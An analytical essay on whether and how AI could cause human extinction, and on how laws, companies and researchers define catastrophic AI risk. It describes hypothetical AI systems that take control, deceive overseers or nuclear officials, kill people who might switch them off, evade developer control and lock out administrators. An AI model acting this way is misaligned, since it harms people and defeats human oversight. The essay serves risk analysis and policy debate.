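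Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The team concluded that enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, if an AI system had them produced without international monitors noticing.

None of these extinctions could happen by accident, according to Vermeer, and an AI system would need four things to bring one about:

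- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without human support, because it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

If it lacked any of them, it would fail. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research.

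So the team did not rule out extinction. Its hypothesis was also fairly easy to defend, since hardly any scenario involving a machine that doesn't exist yet could be conclusive. The findings on particular weapons are more useful because they give physical reasons to doubt that a single attack would kill everyone.

The first item on Vermeer's list, an objective of causing extinction, is harder to accept as a general requirement. The computer whose only goal is to calculate pi would kill everyone without having that objective. Weapons leave survivors, whom someone would have to hunt down deliberately, but an AI system that already ran the world's industry could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of its work.

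### Taking control first

RAND's team looked for ways to kill eight billion people who are still free to resist. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom try to kill a whole population that can still resist. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of nine million surrendered. The Observatory calculates that killing about 0.01 per cent of the population was enough to gain control of the rest. Once an AI system had that kind of control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

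The 0.01 per cent figure is too low, because it leaves out everyone who died in the preceding days of fighting. The Dutch also had a German army in their country, and an AI system would need some equivalent. But the occupation supports the other half of the argument. The Germans and their collaborators later murdered roughly 100,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews, which they could do because they already controlled the police, the population registers and the railways.

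An AI system might not need much force. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or pay them to do what it needs done. It also objects that RAND gave no reason why a machine much more intelligent than the researchers would limit itself to the three technologies they chose. A commenter on the post complains that the Observatory never offers a concrete example of another method, and that it has switched from arguing about extinction to arguing about loss of control. The Observatory answers that control makes killing easier by definition, and that an AI system in secure control would have no reason to hurry.

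The complaint about goalposts seems only partly fair. If control is a step toward extinction, a study of extinction should consider it. But the Observatory assumes that an AI system could take control and keep it, which is the step that most needs an argument. It admits that the scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. RAND's findings make a sudden extermination of free people look very difficult, but they have little bearing on a population already under an AI's control.

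The Observatory also found more cause for concern in the full report than in Vermeer's article. RAND's team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons and judged two of them serious risks: AI could deceive the officials who can authorise a launch, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The team did not class these as extinction risks because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

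### The barriers an extinction has to get past

Both sides are arguing about parts of a longer chain. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps that lead from an AI system to extinction by way of a disaster:

1. A hazardous process begins.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
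6. Attempts to preserve a surviving population, or to recover, also fail.

A test in which a model deceives its overseers is evidence about the start of the chain of events, while RAND's figures on survivors are mostly evidence about the end. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that one weakness may affect several barriers at once.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), reduce the chain to three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

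p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. With invented figures of 10 per cent for c, 20 per cent for g and 1 per cent for e, extinction has a probability of 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000.

Resilience is normally the strongest layer. People live on remote islands, spend months in submarines and store food for years. A disaster that nobody directs, such as an epidemic, is extremely unlikely to reach them all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term *agency risk* for cases where somebody is trying to reach everyone. Such an agent can anticipate how people will try to survive and act against those plans. If that raised e in the example from 1 to 50 per cent, the probability of extinction would rise from one in 5,000 to one in 100, with the other two layers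 as strong as before. One of their examples of such an agent is an AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives.

This is why scattered survivors count for less against an AI system than against a virus. RAND's 800,000 survivors would be safe from a disease that had stopped spreading, but perhaps not from an AI system that was still searching for them. Vermeer's list of requirements covers this by including an AI system's ability to keep operating after society has collapsed. An AI system already in control would weaken several barriers to extinction at once. It could prevent people from both organising a response and building refuges, so multiplying separately estimated probabilities for each barrier would underestimate the probability of extinction.

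### Why an AI system in control might kill people

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects a misaligned AI that has taken over to eventually divert resources away from human use, which would probably end all human life. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends this view in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), but considers only a machine that is completely indifferent to people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that billions of deaths were closer to 50 than to 99 per cent likely. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research also gave estimates there, and explained his reasoning more fully two years later in Redwood's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

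Soares starts with energy, which an AI system could take from living things and, in far greater amounts, from the sun. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It would have little reason to take only one of these sources when it could take both. It would also have reason to act quickly, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies move permanently out of reach while it waits.

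Christiano finds it more plausible that people would die from a less exotic cause, with very fast industrial growth wrecking the climate as a by-product. Greenblatt similarly mentions industry so large that it boils the oceans. He agrees with Soares that everyone would die if an AI had all the power and no motive at all to keep people alive.

People might also be a threat to the AI, because they could build another superintelligence that might be a serious rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them forever. One commenter disagreed, arguing that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would not take many more resources than keeping that person alive.

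An AI system only a little stronger than its opponents would face more risk from leaving people alive than one far more capable than humanity. It might carry out threats to make governments back down, or kill people because it had no other way to be sure they wouldn't resist. Greenblatt therefore expects more deaths from a takeover by weaker systems, and he points out that earlier failed attempts could also kill many people.

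Christiano considers war between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A head start of a few days could decide which system obtained the available resources, even though it would hardly change the total. A system competing for them might strip farmland for materials even if it would prefer to leave people alone. Soares doubts that such wars would last long, because he expects a single system to gain a decisive lead.

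Finally, an AI might want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it would amount to killing them. People feature heavily in its training, so it could acquire odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but does not dismiss it.

### Why it might spare them

The main argument that an AI would spare people is that doing so would take very little of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI system's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that plans to use billions of galaxies over billions of years would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources to that delay. Keeping people alive might mean housing them in shelters while industry ruined the surface. Storing everyone as a computer simulation could take about a thousandth of the resources needed to keep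 them physically alive.

If an AI needed so few of its resources to spare people, even a very faint concern for them might be enough. Christiano observes that humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on minor causes. People protect landscapes they will never visit and treat fictional characters with respect. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be similarly messy, and sees no good reason to be confident that none of them would favour their makers' survival. Soares replies that making a machine care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes far more intelligent, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. He thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something resembling humans, but says it might then replace us with a version it liked better, which he counts as killing us.

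An AI that cares only faintly about humans may not give them even a tiny share of its resources, though a billionth of the reachable galaxies would still be at least one whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Such a shopper buys only peaches, rather than giving apples 1 per cent of the pantry. Greenblatt answers that he means a willingness to make small sacrifices when actual decisions come up, as people often do, rather than a weak preference that any larger prize would outweigh. That kind of concern is coherent, and humans seem to have it, but nobody knows whether training would produce it in a machine.

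Greenblatt gives three circumstances in which an AI system's faint concern for people would not be enough to spare them. The system might be impatient enough to mind a month's delay. It might be racing against others. Or it might be too badly organised to act on such a minor wish, as companies and governments often are. He puts the chance that the system has at least a small motive to spare people at about 85 per cent, and the chance that these obstacles would stop it from acting on that motive at about 20 per cent. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough.

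Much of Greenblatt's 85 per cent comes from possible trade with aliens. The machine might one day meet some who would pay for living humans. He also includes bargains with civilisations it can never contact, in which each side guesses what the other wants and acts on it, expecting the other to do the same. Soares accepts that a machine might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think this is what people have in mind when they ask why it wouldn't leave us alone. Another commenter put the total chance that a machine would care even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. It is hard to choose between that figure and Greenblatt's, because no observation bears on what distant aliens would pay.

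Trade with humans is easier to analyse. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies economists' theories of predatory government to a machine that gives human welfare no weight. Suppose it wants the zinc that people mine. If rival machines want the same output and people can move between them, a machine that steals too much loses its workforce. If there is only one machine and people cannot escape, it still benefits when they produce more, so a patient machine takes only part of their output. Even a machine with no long-term stake in humanity cannot steal goods that don't exist yet. People could threaten to produce only enough to live on, and the machine might then pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is short-sighted.

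All of this depends on the machine wanting something that people make. Soares had already answered a version of the argument in 2023, pointing out that people keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same matter into anything more useful, and that the number of horses fell dramatically once there were cars. A capable enough machine would replace its miners with robots and no longer need human workers. Thompson's model therefore best fits the period before full automation. Being useful as workers might help people survive the early years of machine rule, when Greenblatt also thinks an AI system could find human allies useful.

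Thompson and Christiano also disagree about the effects of competition between machines. Thompson thinks it protects people because they can flee to a better master, while Christiano thinks it is the most likely cause of their deaths. Both could be right in different circumstances. A machine competing for workers has a reason to treat people well, but one fighting for survival may need the land they live on.

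### What the estimates say

The participants have put numbers on their views. All the figures in this table assume that an AI takeover has already happened.

| Source | Deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance that billions die | No figure |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die | About 33% |
| Greenblatt, later edit | 40% chance that more than half die; 20% that more than 99% die | No figure |
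| Greenblatt, September 2025 | About half of all people die, on average | About 25% |
| Levin, 2026 | About 89% of people die, on average | No separate figure |

In Greenblatt's 2025 estimate, industrial expansion contributes about 15 percentage points of the risk of extinction, the takeover itself about 5, and an active wish to kill about 4. In the other 75 per cent of cases, an average of 35 per cent of people die, so the expected death toll is about half of all people. He later raised the chance that industry kills most people from about 25 to 35 per cent in the comments, and put "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25 per cent. If that last figure covers industry alone, as the context suggests, his total for extinction rises to about a third.

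In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin accepts some of this approach but doubts the middle of the range. He thinks people would fight rather than let the oceans heat up, and either they would win early or the machine would exterminate them to end the threat. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest. He also expects a rogue system to behave less rationally than Greenblatt expects, because current models act erratically when they defy people. The comparison with aircraft is loose, because wars and occupations have often killed a large minority of a population and then stopped.

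These numbers are estimates by a few well-informed people, and Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort". They also depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if a machine has rewired them to approve of it, but not if they agree to become computer simulations. Soares would count most such futures as death, so some of the gap between their estimates comes from how they define the word.

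### How much the answer matters

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20 per cent. The risk of extinction from takeover is then 5 per cent if a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, and 19 per cent if 95 per cent do. So if only extinction counts as a catastrophe, people who disagree only about whether an AI would spare humanity can give estimates of the risk that differ almost fourfold.

It changes much less under wider definitions. *Misalignment or misuse?* also counts takeovers that leave people alive but without control of their future, so nearly the whole 20 per cent could qualify. Freitas Groff (2023) found a similar gap in *AI Reference Classes*, a rough exercise that derived probabilities from analogies such as the impact of human intelligence and of corporations. Its average estimates were about 0.03 to 4 per cent for human extinction by 2070 and about 16 to 26 per cent for AI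 control of the resources that humans now hold.

People who judge the future by the total well-being it contains have another reason to give little weight to whether an AI would spare humanity. Sparing people would take little from the AI because they would be left with perhaps a billionth of the universe's resources. If humanity would otherwise have settled many galaxies and used them well, the survival of a few billion people in shelters would be only a small improvement on extinction. Greenblatt and Christiano both think a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived, and Greenblatt doubts that a death toll of 25 per cent rather than 90 per cent should change what anybody does about AI.

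Most people probably care more about whether they and their families will live than about distant galaxies. For them, and for anyone who gives special weight to people now alive, the difference between those two death tolls is more than five billion lives. One commenter on Soares's post therefore argues that people whose real concern is the loss of the galaxies shouldn't tell the public that everyone will almost certainly die. The commenter compares this to climate activists claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares denies that he is misleading anyone. He says he hasn't studied the more exotic ways of surviving in depth, but the plausible ones he can see all involve something he would call death.

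## Where do laws and companies set the threshold?

Laws need a more precise definition of "catastrophe" than philosophy does, because they have to specify when a company's duties begin. The American states that have passed laws on the most powerful AI models define a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, a threshold far below extinction.

### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

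The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model "will materially contribute to" either of two results. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

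- It gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially. A fall in share prices does not count as lost property, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. Injuries count the same as deaths, so an incident that broke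 51 people's legs and killed nobody could qualify.

The committee's analysis also explains the choice of causes. An expert working group had advised the state to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what search engines and other older technologies already allow. Each item on the list describes something that used to take expert knowledge. For example, a search engine can lead a user to articles about dangerous germs, but a frontier model can also combine their contents and guide the user through the work.

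California's definition requires relatively little harm but is strict about how the harm comes about. It covers a sect that plans an epidemic with a chatbot's expert help, and a paperclip maximiser that escapes from its factory. It doesn't cover the economy that gradually stops growing food, even if billions starve, because no single incident causes the famine. The medical AI that takes over every government without hurting anyone has evaded its users' control, but the risk of such a takeover is catastrophic under the law only if the AI also damages or takes a great deal of property.

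### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition almost word for word. New York's version is in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrites the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's is in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York's governor signed the new version in March 2026 to bring the act into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's later alert, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three definitions "virtually identical". Both newer laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's is in force.

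None of these laws bans dangerous models. California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for how good the plan must be. Illinois will require such plans from 2028, along with a yearly audit by an outside firm. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from their bill. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

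All three states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which have an even lower threshold. Developers must report any death or injury that results from loss of control of a model. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but all three allow only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

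Under California law, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a reportable incident only if someone is hurt as a result. Legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm in response to objections to the bill. This looks like a mistake for stolen weights, because by the time someone is hurt, the thief has already used the model.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" rather than a casualty figure. The term covers significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if those effects can spread widely through the products that others build on a model. A European regulator could therefore consider damage to elections or civil rights, which the American definitions leave out unless it comes with injuries or lost property. However, a company can argue for a long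 time about what "significant" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, note that the code of practice for general-purpose models treats loss of control as a systemic risk.

### Conduct that would be a crime

Under California's clause on unsupervised conduct, a court would imagine a person in the machine's place and decide whether that person would be guilty of a crime. The court therefore wouldn't have to decide whether a machine can commit one. But murder generally requires malice, and theft requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else, so the court would have to decide what the imagined person had in mind.

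Suppose an AI system running a power grid burns out a transmission line and 60 hospital patients die. A person who did this carelessly might be guilty of manslaughter, which isn't on California's list. A person who did it to stop the hospital from reporting a fault, knowing that patients would die, would be guilty of murder, which is on the list. Whether the clause covers the blackout could therefore depend on what the system "knew" and was trying to achieve, and the statute includes no test for either.

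The words "evading the control" also suggest that the model does something to get free, as does the reporting rule about "deceptive techniques". The European code instead describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under that wording, a model could be out of control without trying to be, for instance because its operators had lost the passwords. This makes the European definition easier to apply, since nobody has to work out a model's aims, but it also includes events that are much less alarming.

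Stix and colleagues point out that a literal reading of "loss of control" would include an AI coding tool that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, would exclude that case because it reserves the term for situations with "no clear path to regaining control".

### What the companies count as catastrophic

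AI companies have set higher thresholds in their own safety policies. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks published in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used nearly the same scale, defining "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures are very roughly a hundred times those in the state laws.

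Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lists capabilities that would call for extra precautions, but doesn't specify a death toll. One such capability is giving a poorly resourced group substantial help towards a mass-casualty attack. According to Stix and colleagues, the framework also covers abilities that could help a system to "undermine human control".

In practice, companies mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do, before it has harmed anyone. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos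 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about a single model, while the statement to investors was about the company's research as a whole. Faster research does no harm in itself, so a threshold like this serves as a warning rather than a measure of severity.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately when it considers how the company's own use of its models could go wrong. The state laws do not make this distinction.

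### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single term "loss of control" with three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Their examples are the deleted database and an AI shopping assistant that bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to stop, though people can do it at a price. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to take the systems offline.
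- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The degrees differ in severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing further harm and to interrupt the process it has already started. The harm can end in this sense even if nobody repairs the damage already done.

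Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications to see what researchers mean by loss of control, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 contained enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded, including two engineered pandemics and a war, four ended in human extinction, and none was a deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not cover minor incidents like those happening now, because that would be "crying wolf". But researchers are unlikely to write a detailed scenario about a deleted database, so the absence of small incidents from the literature is weak evidence about what the term ought to mean.

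The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion. This is the US government's 2011 threshold of $1 billion for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The top line is existential catastrophe, and the researchers found no figure for it in the literature. They place extinction at $550 trillion, or about $67,000 for each person alive, a figure that evidently excludes the value of later generations.

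The scale between these points is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62 and extinction scores 100. The loss looks more than halfway to extinction on the chart, although extinction would do about 400,000 times as much damage.

A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore scores the same on severity and persistence, and the chart can't show a severe but brief event or a mild but permanent one. They also leave out disempowerment because it is so uncertain, although a permanent loss of power in which nobody dies is the clearest case where a persistence score would add information to a severity score. The idea of two axes is sound, but the study hasn't really tested it. Stix and colleagues call the dollar figures an imperfect proxy and invite others to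 find a better one.

### The MIT study's five levels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, uses a five-level scale of harm. For each of 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, the 272 experts divided 100 points among the levels to show how likely each amount of harm was by 2030. They considered one future in which nobody takes additional precautions against AI risks and another in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective ones. The experts answered in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and change their ratings.

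MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the full scale, defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
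| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if no additional precautions are taken. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5 per cent. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, the estimates were 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent for the concentration of power, 16.6 per cent for competition between developers and 12.8 per cent for false information.

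With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent. The experts thought the public and people who use AI were the most vulnerable, but developers and governments were the most responsible for addressing the risks.

Axios described the top result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The study doesn't support that death toll. Its instructions told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also be at level 5. Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 but did about $125 billion of damage, would have reached that level. The scale in effect equates a million deaths with $100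 billion, or $100,000 per death. California's ratio is $20 million per person, much closer to the roughly $13 million that US agencies use as the value of preventing one death.

The scale also has no level for a $50 billion loss, which is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5. The researchers admit that the entries at each level may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of more than one million. They say the percentages summarize what experts believe and are not measured frequencies.

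No one can combine the percentages into a total either, because the categories overlap. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10 per cent and the other six at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be almost 90 per cent.

### One line or several

The same events rank very differently on these scales. In the table, each event is a single incident in which a frontier model evades its developer's control:

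| Event | State laws | MIT study | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths, little damage | Catastrophic | Substantial | Deviation |
| $2 billion of damage, no deaths | Catastrophic | Severe | Bounded loss of control |
| 2 million deaths | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Bounded loss of control |
| Human extinction | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Strict loss of control |

The first entry under Apollo Research assumes that people stop the system easily and that each death counts as a $13 million loss, for a total of about $660 million. An incident can therefore count as a catastrophe under California law but not count as loss of control at all for Apollo Research.

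Supporters of the low threshold mainly want to act early. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that its purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes incident reports as a way to find and address harms before they escalate. It also cites the "evidence dilemma" that legislators face, in which early rules may turn out to be unnecessary but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. A reporting rule imposes a fairly light burden and produces evidence whether or not stricter rules prove necessary. If the threshold were a million deaths, officials might learn nothing useful until it was too late to act.

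A low threshold is also easier to enforce. A court can count the injured and estimate the cost of a burnt-out power station, but it could hardly decide whether a company had destroyed most of the expected value of humanity's future. If the threshold were extinction, no court would be left to enforce it afterward. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could not use that rule if it were unclear what the term covered.

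The objection is that "catastrophic" now covers both ordinary disasters and permanent ones. Road crashes kill 50 people worldwide about every 22 minutes without endangering humanity's future. A company that wants to reduce catastrophic risk, as California defines it, could reasonably spend its whole budget on preventing cyberattacks that cause $1 billion in damage, because they are much more likely than a machine takeover and much easier to prevent. People who read headlines about catastrophic risk may also mistake a forecast of billion-dollar losses for a forecast of doom, or learn to ignore the word.

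This seems a weak objection to the reporting rules. A threshold is a minimum, so a developer that has to report 51 deaths also has to report a million. The objection is stronger against the published safety plans, because developers may use "multiple-tiered thresholds" in them but don't have to. A legislature could require a separate tier for irreversible harm, and Anthropic's risk report suggests that companies can make this distinction. The tier would have to depend on what a model can do, because by the time anyone could prove that a loss of control was permanent, it would be too late for the rule to restrain anyone.

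## What would make a machine's hostility goal-directed?

A court applying California's law on frontier models may have to decide what a machine was trying to do. Forecasters have the same problem, because a machine that kills people on purpose will behave differently from one that kills them as a side effect.

### Ends, means, side effects and accidents

Suppose an AI system that runs a paperclip factory causes mass death. The deaths could be an end, if the system wants people dead and makes paperclips only to pay for the weapons. They could be a means, if it wants paperclips and kills people because they would otherwise switch it off. In both of these cases the system is hostile. The deaths could instead be a foreseen side effect, if it builds over people's farmland knowing that they will starve and gives this no weight. In that case it is indifferent. Or the deaths could be an accident,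 if it mistakenly believes that a gas it vents is harmless.

Philosophers often explain the difference between intending and foreseeing harm with two bomber pilots. One bombs a town to terrify the enemy into surrender. The other bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the attack will kill just as many people in the houses next door. If all the civilians survived, the terror bomber's plan would have failed, while the factory bomber's would have gone better than expected. Many ethicists, following Thomas Aquinas, think this difference affects how wrong the act is, while others think it doesn't matter because the victims die either way.

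The distinction matters for forecasting, whoever is right about the ethics, because it affects what the agent does next. The machine that takes farmland would leave alone anyone who found food elsewhere. The machine that protects its power supply would target anyone who could still turn it off, and the machine whose goal is to kill people would target everyone.

A machine that kills people for their atoms is hard to classify because, strictly speaking, it needs the atoms and not the deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject describes such a machine, an AI that neither hates you nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else. The philosopher Philippa Foot discussed a similar excuse, in which trapped cavers dynamite a fat man who is blocking the exit and say they meant only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Few people accept this, because blowing someone to pieces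 always kills them. Critch and Tsimerman evidently don't accept it either, since they class their story about machines that turn people into building material and fuel as an intentional omnicide.

The distinction also explains why schemes that ask about intent disagree about the paperclip maximiser:

| How the machine kills | Role of the deaths | Critch and Tsimerman | Slattery and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
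|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts people because it wants them dead | End | Intentional | Intentional | Misalignment |
| Kills people who might switch it off | Means | Intentional | Intentional | Misalignment |
| Builds over farmland, knowing people will starve | Foreseen side effect | Unintentional | Intentional | Misalignment |
| Vents a gas it believes to be harmless | Accident | Unintentional | Unintentional | Mistake |

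Shah and colleagues, like Slattery and colleagues, classify harms by whether they were foreseen, not whether they were intended. None of the three schemes distinguishes harm as an end from harm as a means. That distinction could matter because a machine that kills only to stay on might stop if people could credibly promise not to switch it off.

### When does a machine have a goal?

To call a real machine's hostility goal-directed, someone has to show that the machine has goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do: use the laws of physics, use what its designers built it to do, or assume that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He called the third method the intentional stance. It is the only practical way to play against a chess computer, because nobody could trace its electric currents in time, but anyone who knows the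 game can predict that it will rescue a threatened queen. For Dennett, a system has goals if people can reliably predict its behaviour this way. The method also works to some extent for a thermostat, but people can predict a thermostat's behaviour just as well from its wiring diagram.

Critics object that this makes goals a matter of the observer's convenience. A Martian who could trace every current would not need to attribute desires to the chess computer, or to us. Dennett answered that the Martian would miss a real pattern: many different sequences of currents would all have ended with the queen out of danger.

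Behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that it finds new routes to the same outcome when something blocks the old one, so observers can test for it by watching how a system responds to obstacles. The psychologist William James pointed out in 1890 that iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But filings blocked by a card stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo climbs the wall between them. A heat-seeking missile is goal-directed to a limited degree, because it can follow an aircraft that turns, but not one that lands and switches off its engines.

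Changing a system's circumstances also helps show which goal it has. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to open chests with keys. Its behaviour in training fitted either of two goals, opening chests or collecting keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

Similar tests could distinguish the four kinds of harm. Suppose a warehouse robot runs a man down. If it would have carried on to the shelf behind him when he stepped aside, it wasn't aiming at him, and its sensor records might show whether it had detected him. If it would have followed him, but only while he was holding the remote control that switches it off, it was using harm as a means to avoid being switched off. If it would have followed him whatever he was holding, hurting him was probably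 its goal, unless it had a reason that nobody has thought of. Experiments on existing AI models can vary a situation in much the same way, although a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Not everyone agrees that intelligent machines must have goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it, though he sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, defend the view that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report.

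### Does hostility require feelings?

None of these tests depends on whether the machine feels anything. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which leaves open whether such a mind has conscious experience because he is mainly interested in what it would cause. A chess computer attacks its opponent's king without anger. Fear makes an animal drop what it is doing and get away from a threat, but a machine could do the same by calculation.

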